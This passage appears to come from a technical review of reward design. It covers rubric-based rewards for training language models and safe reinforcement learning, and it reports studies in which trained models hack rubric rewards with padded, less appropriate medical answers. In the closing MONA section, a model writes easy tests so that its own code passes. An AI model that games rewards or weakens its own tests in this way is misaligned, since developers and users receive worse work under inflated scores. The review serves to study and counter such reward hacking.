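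### From a prompt to a reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a typical rubric. The prompt comes from someone who has been in a car accident and wants to know why their neck and abdomen hurt. The rubric has 32 criteria, whose weights total 233.

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | 4.3% |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | 3.9% |
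| States that the pain is occurring after a car accident | 8 | 3.4% |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries | 7 | 3.0% |

The judge reads the prompt and the answer, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Its verdict, $s_i$, is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the usual way of combining the verdicts explicit aggregation:

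$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Some rubrics give negative weights to things an answer should avoid, and the reward is limited to between 0 and 1. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

In this rubric, repeating the user's statement that the pain followed an accident earns 80% as much credit as listing the warning signs. Gunjal and colleagues also describe implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score.

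### Rubrics shaped like trees

A rubric can also be a tree. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to test whether AI agents can replicate published AI research. The top of the tree represents the whole replication, the branches divide it into smaller parts, and the leaves are criteria that a judge can check individually. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, so a leaf's share of the total score is the product of the shares along its path from the top.

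Suppose a medical rubric gives 60% of the score to urgent care, 30% to possible causes and 10% to presentation. If urgent care has two equally weighted criteria, each is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% of the total. If possible causes has ten equally weighted criteria, each is worth 3%. Adding ten more reduces each to 1.5% but leaves the branch at 30%. In a flat list, the ten extra criteria would raise the combined weight of the causes unless the designer adjusted the other weights. HPRS has the same weakness when comfort requirements are added.

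A tree of weighted averages lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. It gives the same result as a flat list that weights each leaf by its share of the total, so an answer that ignores urgent care and gets everything else right still scores 40%. To prevent this, the designer would have to multiply the scores of the other branches by the urgent care score.

*PaperBench* was built for evaluation, where a flaw in the rubric makes a score less accurate but doesn't change the agent. In training, the model can earn reward by exploiting the same flaw.

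### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect by using the weighted sum to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical prompts. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, which compared eight answers per prompt. The researchers tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

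The evaluation had two measures, each scored out of 100 on criteria that did not appear in training. Coverage is the score on criteria that were written for each conversation and resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. These are averages over three training runs, and appropriateness fell in every run.

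The smaller model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't too wordy or unclear.

An edit test helps to explain this. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit affected the reward. They compared the weighted sum with two rewards that group the criteria. The table gives the average changes in reward on a scale of 0 to 100.

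| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, removing the most important advice lowers the score by no more than harmless rephrasing changes it. If the effects add up, a model that removes the advice and names one more item gains about six points.

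### Grouping criteria that must hold together

Their method, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. A language model forms the groups once, before training. It also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

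For the car accident, the 32 criteria become four groups.

| Group | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

This is a form of gating within groups, but it does not give the emergency priority over the rest. The reward is still a weighted sum across groups, so an answer that misses the emergency can earn 75% of the maximum reward. Possible causes count twice as much as recognising an emergency because a group's weight depends on the number and weights of its criteria.

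The requirements within a group have no priority order either. The emergency group also requires the answer to tell the patient not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but leaves this out gets the same score for the group as one that calls the situation harmless. Removing the key advice can therefore leave the score unchanged if the answer has already failed the group, which may explain why this edit lowers the score so little in the test.

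The next table shows how the reward affected Qwen3-4B after training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
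| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more and had the highest coverage apart from its partial-credit version, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The trained model could still earn a higher reward by adding material for other groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters.

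The overall score and partial credit both did as well as ProRubric without an explicit gate. The evidence therefore supports judging related criteria together, but doesn't show that a strict gate works better than a softer judgement of the whole answer.

### Weights, length and training data

Heavier weights for important criteria did not help. The researchers tripled the weights of the criteria they classed as critical, which made up 13.5% of the total, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised unnecessary tests, but appropriateness hardly changed. Much steeper weights could still help, because if all criteria had started with equal weights, an answer could have failed every critical one in this test and still earned about 62% of the reward.

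The researchers also tested whether the length of the answers caused the problem. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's answers, so length may still be part of the problem. The researchers also compared ProRubric with the weighted-sum model under the same limit of 2,048 tokens. A judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs where its preference was consistent.

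Another way to limit reward hacking is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a strong penalty, the models trained with both methods stayed close to the untrained model and learned little. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. The ProRubric model kept most of its original appropriateness while improving its coverage.

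The researchers also trained a model to imitate a published set of answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six samples. This model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing good answers with a rubric therefore did not cause the collapse that occurred when GRPO optimised the rubric score directly. However, the imitation-trained model's score on MedQA, a medical exam that uses no rubric, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

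Missing criteria also contributed to the collapse. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. This raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, which shows that grouping and better criteria can work together. The researchers left the criterion out of their main method because it is nearly the same as the physician criteria used in the test.

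### Limits of the model judges

Language models judged all these answers. On an existing set of answers, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, while the average physician scored 0.65 for agreement with other physicians. On criteria about complex responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. Physicians did not assess the newly trained models, so these results cannot establish how safe the models' advice would be for patients.

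The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 points when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, which belongs to a third family, were lower overall but also showed that the weighted sum was harmful. The untrained model scored 33.7, the weighted sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the grouped criteria without rewriting 22.4.

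Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. In the medical pairs where they had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model 66% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94% of the time. They disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to it in 33% of the pairs with a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

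DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could have favoured the method. This probably had little effect, since appropriateness was 38.1 when another model wrote the groups and 39.8 in the matching original run.

The pattern was weaker outside medicine. The researchers compared domains on four general criteria, including whether an answer puts the main request first and avoids repetition. The scores, averaged over three runs, changed as follows.

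| Domain | Change with the weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Everyday dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, training with either reward improved the answers. On science tasks, the model had to add explanations to meet the criteria, because just naming a relevant item usually earned nothing. It still lost points for unrequested material.

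### Requiring the essential criteria first

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate. Its method, RLR³, trains a model to answer questions about images. It divides the criteria into essential ones, such as naming the correct object, and additional ones, such as mentioning a supporting detail. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of all the scores.

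If the correct object has a weight of 3 and two supporting details have weights of 1 each, a plain weighted sum gives 40% of the reward to an answer with both details but the wrong object. RLR³ gives that answer no reward, because lower-priority criteria count only after the answer has met the higher-priority ones. This makes RLR³ closer to HPRS than ProRubric is.

If every answer in a group passes a threshold on a criterion, RLR³ rescales their scores to between 0.5 and 1 before it applies the gate, which stretches the differences between them. Suppose two essential criteria require the model to copy two labels from an image. If the best answers score 1 on both, an answer that scores 0.97 on both can end up with 0.5 on each. Two partial scores close the gate, so this nearly perfect answer gets zero. Whether an answer passes the gate can therefore depend on the other answers in its group.

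Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with a reward based only on checking the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of questions and averaged its results over 15 tests.

| Training collection | Untrained model | Final answer only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 73.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 73.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points do not show that the gate helps, because RLR³ also adds rubrics, rescales scores and checks criteria more reliably, and Yu and colleagues did not train a version with these changes but no gate. For each method, they also picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same 15 tests they reported, which somewhat inflates both sets of results.

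Tests support the way RLR³ checks criteria. Where possible, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two. This lowers the risk that the model gives credit for something the answer never states. In answers that discussed the problem without giving a final answer, the checker wrongly accepted 11.5% of the criteria, compared with 15.1% without the program. In answers written to fool the checker, it wrongly accepted 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it.

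Accurate checking is especially important for a gate because a single error can erase the whole reward. If an answer meets four essential criteria and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the answer gets zero about 19% of the time. With a weighted sum, each error would remove only that criterion's share of the reward.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to errors by the judge and to what the rubric leaves out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three more capable models check the results.

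Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria, weighted by importance, that all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it was much lower but still well above zero, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

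The judges' errors fell into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the exact point required.

The first type is a particular risk for ProRubric, where the judge gives one verdict for a whole group of requirements. If the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them, the gate fails. RLR³ avoids part of this risk by judging each criterion separately and then calculating the gate.

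Answers got worse even with the stronger judge. The checking models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers too much for what they include and penalise faults too little. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight was on things the answer should include, and 8.6% was on correctness or things it should avoid. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

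*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the weighted sum, but the two explanations are compatible. Missing criteria leave some faults unpunished, and a weighted sum lets easy additions offset the faults that the rubric does punish. The paper's medical experiments support both explanations, because appropriateness improved both when the researchers changed the aggregation and when they added a criterion.

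Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on missing criteria is weaker because it shows only a correlation. They did not train models with rebalanced rubrics to see whether answer quality recovered. They also trained only one model in each setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, their method leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, often 30% or 50%. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can compare them fairly.

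A model's trick for satisfying one criterion now earns a reward only when that criterion is present. An answer that does well on many criteria is less affected by which ones are missing. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 10 points over their group, before GRPO's normalisation. The first gets all 10 from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep 5 points on average. The standard deviation is 5 points for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second, so the first gets a much noisier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

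They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on new medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, even though its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The table gives this model's scores from Claude, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

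| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping near the peak would have avoided more of the loss, but a developer needs a reliable second judge to know when to stop. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than no dropout. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

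Rubrics sometimes contain several criteria with nearly the same requirement. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being left out independently, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested leaving out similar criteria together, so that the requirement remains only 50% of the time. This change further improved the stronger judge's score at every model size.

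POW3R, which was compared with dropout, gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. In medicine, POW3R's late score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. This shows a weakness of weighting criteria by how much they help the model learn, but it doesn't test weighting them by importance.

Dropout also applies equally to high-priority and low-priority criteria. At a 50% rate, it removes the criterion about urgent care on about half of the steps, as often as it removes one about formatting. If an important requirement appears only once, its signal becomes especially noisy. A designer could keep the essential criteria at every step and apply dropout only to the others, but then any trick that satisfied an essential criterion would earn a reward at every step.

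### How gates make rewards sparse again

A gate can leave the model with little to learn from. When ProRubric put all the criteria in one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, and GRPO gets no training signal from such a set. Appropriateness was as good as with several groups, but coverage was lower.

Suppose a rubric has 12 independent criteria and an answer meets each with probability 0.8. About 7% of answers meet all 12, so 57% of sets of eight answers contain none that do. If the designer divides the criteria into four groups of three, an answer passes each group about half the time, and the eight answers almost never get identical rewards. Smaller groups therefore provide more information, but they also let the model make up for failing one group by passing another.

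Partial credit is another solution. In ProRubric's experiments, letting the judge score each group from 0 to 3 worked about as well as the strict version.

The designer can also add criteria gradually. A model that starts with three of the 12 criteria meets all three in 51% of its answers. If it later learns to meet each criterion 95% of the time, it meets all 12 in 54% of its answers. Starting with the most important criteria would follow the priority order, but the reward would not measure the others at first.

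New criteria can also help if they distinguish answers that currently have the same score. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work that updates rubrics during training by comparing pairs of answers. These updates can separate tied answers, but the designer still has to decide how important the new difference is.

### Rewarding newly met criteria at each step

Agents that take many steps can also be rewarded for progress before they complete the task. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed 96.5% of its attempts at several long tasks. In 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare, every attempt failed. Yet human annotators and a language model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were informative, for example because they were valid or made measurable progress.

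TRCA uses a rubric for individual steps. A language model writes this rubric before training, with criteria for finding useful evidence, completing part of the task and taking invalid actions. The training program checks each step against the rubric without calling a judge model.

Part of the reward depends on each step by itself, so it can pay repeatedly for the same condition. The other part rewards only conditions that the agent meets for the first time:

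$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

The potential, $\Phi_t$, is the total weight of the evidence and task conditions that the agent has met so far. For example, if the rubric for heating a cup and putting it on a table has five task conditions with a weight of 0.2 each, the agent gets 0.2 when it first picks up the cup. It gets nothing more from this part of the reward if it puts the cup down and picks it up again.

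Giving credit for each condition the agent meets resembles potential-based shaping, but it can change which policy is best. The potential still counts a condition that the agent later undoes, and it does not return to zero at the end of the episode. Failed attempts can therefore earn different totals. This lets the model learn from groups of attempts in which none succeeds, but the criteria also partly redefine the task.

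TRCA adds these step rewards to the reward for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than competing methods. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its average score on seven sets of search questions was 1.9% to 18.3% higher.

The advantage was less consistent on individual household chores in ALFWorld. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded in 92.5% of cleaning tasks and 95.9% of tasks that involved picking up and placing an object, compared with 73.9% and 82.9% for GRPO. But HCAPO scored higher on cleaning (97.6%), and GraphGPO scored higher on picking up and placing (97.8%).

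TRCA makes rewards more frequent by adding up progress on different conditions, so it does not enforce a priority order among them. An agent can earn credit for finding evidence even if it never completes the most important part of the task. The designer could enforce a strict priority by counting the less important conditions only after the agent meets the essential ones, but the agent would get less feedback until then.

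## What a priority-weighted reward does and does not do for safety

"Safety comes first" can describe four different properties of a learning agent. It can mean that the delivery robot endangers few people while it learns, stays below a fixed rate of dangerous trips after training, never accepts more danger in exchange for more deliveries, or avoids harms its designer did not list. A robot can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a robot that trains in a simulator hurts nobody while it learns but may still be dangerous afterwards.

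| Meaning of "safety comes first" | What a gated reward does |
|---|---|
| Few violations during training | Nothing directly |
| A bound on violations after training | Discourages violations but sets no limit |
| No trading of safety for success | Prevents the trade within one state, but not across episodes |
| Safety in respects nobody wrote down | Nothing |

A gate withholds reward after a collision, so the agent has to collide to learn to avoid collisions. If its crash rate falls linearly from 50% to 1% over 10,000 episodes, it crashes about 2,550 times. Shaping can add to these failures, as it did when agents walked into lava early in training.

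After training, HPRS agents met every safety requirement in 85% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, but the reward did not guarantee those rates. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 consecutive episodes without a crash, under the conditions in which the robot will work.

Gating helps most with stopping an agent from trading safety for lower-priority goals, because no amount of comfort makes up for a collision in the same state. But a policy that crashes more often can still score higher overall by finishing more often, as policy X could against policy Y. Rubrics that gate only within groups also let a high score in one group make up for a low score in another. Gating doesn't prevent harms that the requirements leave out, so a robot that waits in front of an emergency exit keeps its full score if no requirement covers exits.

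### Putting a limit on violations

Constrained learning takes safety out of the reward. Violations add to a separate cost, and the designer sets a limit, $d$, on the expected cost per episode:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected cost. If an episode costs 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the highest acceptable violation rate. The usual algorithm combines the two quantities with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on violations:

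$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase $L$. It also raises the Lagrange multiplier when violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below the limit. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian, a standard version that updates the multiplier from the average violations in recent episodes.

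Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast, delivering 95% of parcels and endangering someone on 5% of trips, or slowly, delivering 80% and endangering nobody. Trips that endanger someone are limited to 1%. Fast driving scores higher until the penalty weight reaches 3, because $0.95 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.80$. With $\eta = 10$, the weight rises by 0.4 after each update with fast driving and falls by 0.1 after each update with slow driving. The robot therefore ends up switching between the two, driving fast about a fifth of the time and endangering someone on 1% of trips on average, exactly the limit.

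The agent therefore uses all the danger the limit allows if doing so helps it deliver. A fixed penalty does not even guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. With a constant penalty of 2, the robot always drives fast. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a training method for robot-control models, makes the same objection that fixed penalties can still favour high-reward trajectories that exceed the safety limit.

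An average cost can also hide rare, severe failures. A language model's designer might want every possible answer to have a negative cost, meaning that it is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so many methods limit the expected cost instead. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49 and the model meets the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight updated during training, with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the threshold. This removes the separate multiplier update, but a batch with one very unsafe answer can still meet the threshold.

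### Moving safety out of HPRS

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, applied constrained learning to the kind of task for which HPRS was designed. Each safety requirement has its own cost, which is 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise, and its own limit. The base reward still depends on the target, and HPRS shaping covers only the target and comfort. For the driving task, the potential would change from $S(1 + L(1+C))$ to

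$$\Psi = L\,(1 + C)$$

The potential no longer drops to zero in a collision, so safety depends on the limits. The shaping reward in this version is $\gamma\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$, which includes the discount factor missing from the 2025 formula.

The algorithm also tries to prevent safety from getting worse during training. It records episodes with the current policy and uses some of them to train a candidate policy. It then estimates the candidate's costs without running it, by weighting each remaining episode by how much more or less likely the candidate is than the current policy to take the same actions. A statistical test gives an upper bound on each cost. The candidate replaces the current policy only if every bound is below its threshold, which is either an acceptable level or the current policy's estimated cost.

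With an error allowance of 5%, a new policy has at least a 95% chance of being at least as safe as the old one on every safety requirement. The guarantee applies to one update at a time. If each update had an independent 5% chance of making safety worse, the chance of at least one harmful update would exceed 50% after 14 updates. The first policy may also be dangerous, and the guarantee only limits the chance that an update makes safety worse.

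The importance weights become a problem in long episodes. If the candidate policy is 5% more likely than the old policy to take each of 200 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of about 17,000 and can dominate the estimate. The algorithm therefore needs small policy changes or a lot of data, and it keeps the old policy when there is too little data.

Berducci and Grosu tested the algorithm on a cart that had to balance a pole near a goal for 200 steps. With a well-chosen learning rate, an ordinary policy-gradient method also reduced the cost and learned faster. With a learning rate ten times higher, the ordinary method's cost fluctuated widely, while their algorithm's cost kept decreasing with only small fluctuations. These results come from five runs per setting on one simple task. They tested the shaping separately from the safe updates and did not compare the updates with other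 constrained methods.

### Gates and limits on the same driving task

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) directly compared a gate with limits in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score is gated, so it is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures.

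One version of GRPO used this gated score as its reward. Constrained GRPO used the weighted average as its objective and set a 1% limit on each of three violations. It left out traffic lights, which the model almost always obeyed. These are the results on real driving scenes.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
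| GRPO, gated reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| GRPO, weighted sum with tuned weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Training on the gated score lowered that score on the test scenes and raised the collision rate from 4.7% to 10.3%. Girgis and colleagues blame the gate for removing the learning signal whenever any violation occurs. Another possible cause is that when every path in a group passes the gate, their scores differ only in progress and comfort, so GRPO pushes the car to drive further.

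The limits improved safety but reduced progress to below the starting model's level. They also did not hold on the test scenes. Constrained GRPO had a collision limit of 1% but caused collisions in 4.3% of the real scenes and 14.7% of a second, synthetic set. PPO-Lagrangian did better on the synthetic set, with collisions in 10.5% of scenes and a gated score of 0.536, compared with 0.516 for Constrained GRPO. Enforcing a limit on the training scenes therefore does not guarantee that the model will meet it on others, so the designer still has to test the result.

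How the algorithm combines the signals also matters. Constrained GRPO normalises each signal separately, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers. When Girgis and colleagues added the signals first, raising one multiplier also changed the influence of the other signals, because all the signals shared one normalisation. The car stayed on the drivable area in 88.7% of scenes with this method, compared with 92.8% when the signals were normalised separately.

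### Optimising safety first and performance second

A designer who sets a limit needs some idea of what level of safety is possible, but lexicographic learning does not require this. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent optimise the most important objective first, then the next one among the policies that are best, or nearly best, on the first. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only if the first letters are the same.

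Their value-based algorithm learns separate action values for each objective. In each state it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance, $\tau$, of the best, then picks the one that is best for performance. A larger $\tau$ therefore lets the agent give up more safety. Suppose a car's safety values are 0.990 for braking, 0.985 for steering round an obstacle and 0.900 for accelerating, and that accelerating is best for performance and braking is worst. The car brakes with $\tau = 0.001$, steers with $\tau = 0.01$ and accelerates with $\tau = 0.1$.

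Small losses can accumulate over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected return on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound allows a loss of 1, so it gives no protection if a safe episode is worth 1. Their proof that the agent reaches an exactly lexicographic policy needs a tolerance smaller than every gap between action values, and the designer usually cannot know those gaps beforehand.

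Strict priority can also make an agent useless. A delivery robot that puts safety first will stay parked if parking is slightly safer than any delivery. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the value-based agent was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward. Two policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, all the methods had about as many collisions as a random driver, but the lexicographic agents learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but for a real car it would mean pursuing performance before solving safety.

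The algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids new violations during training by using only recorded data. The agent first learns to reduce the cost, then to increase the reward, with a multiplier to keep the cost from rising again. Another version handles several safety requirements in ranked order. The paper reports fewer violations and better performance than constrained methods trained on recorded data. The method has to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so it cannot discover a safe manoeuvre that nobody tried. Violations may also have occurred while the data was being recorded.

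Another way to protect people during training is to block the agent's dangerous actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that such methods can give safety priority at execution while the policy continues to learn. For example, a program could forbid any speed from which the car cannot stop before the wall. This protection depends on how accurately the program models the car. At 3 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.9 metres to stop. If a slippery floor halves its braking, it needs 1.8 metres, and a program that still assumes normal braking can allow a speed that leads to a crash.

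### How dense rewards spread a designer's mistakes

All these methods depend on which requirements the designer lists, how the designer ranks them and how a program measures them. A dense reward applies any mistake in these choices at every step. An error that adds 0.01 to the reward per step adds 3 over a 300-step episode, three times a final reward of 1. Errors in a correctly built potential-based reward cancel over the episode, but errors in a base reward, a rubric or a cost do not.

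Gating makes a wrong priority order especially harmful. If a designer mistakenly ranks punctuality above bystanders' safety, a robot with a punctuality score of 0.3 gets only 30% of the credit for keeping clear of people. A weighted sum with the same mistake would give safety too little weight, but lateness would not further reduce the credit for safety.

A correct requirement can be dangerous if it is measured badly. For example, a laser scanner may not detect a glass door, so the program gives a robot full credit for keeping its distance while it drives towards the glass. Separate scores for each requirement can help the designer find this kind of error, because the robot will hit something while its distance score is still perfect. Separate scores cannot reveal a missing requirement, such as keeping the emergency exit clear.

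### When the reward covers only the outcome

If the agent is rewarded only for the final outcome, as these problems might suggest, the reward does not depend on how the agent gets there. Over a long task, the agent can learn to change the conditions under which its work will be judged.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. At least two actions have to work together, and neither would earn the high return alone. Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent chooses each action for its immediate reward, $r^I$, plus an overseer's approval, $r^A$, which reflects how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

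$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 0$ and an added reward for foresight. Potential-based shaping could not supply that foresight, because with $\gamma = 0$ its reward reduces to $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action. MONA's added reward is meant to change which policy is best.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1, and the model's code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the sum of both rewards, which is 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it reinforces easy tests. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the first reward,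 which is 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing from making the tests easy, or from making them thorough unless the overseer rewards that.

Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each method with ten random seeds. The setting is somewhat artificial because they prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

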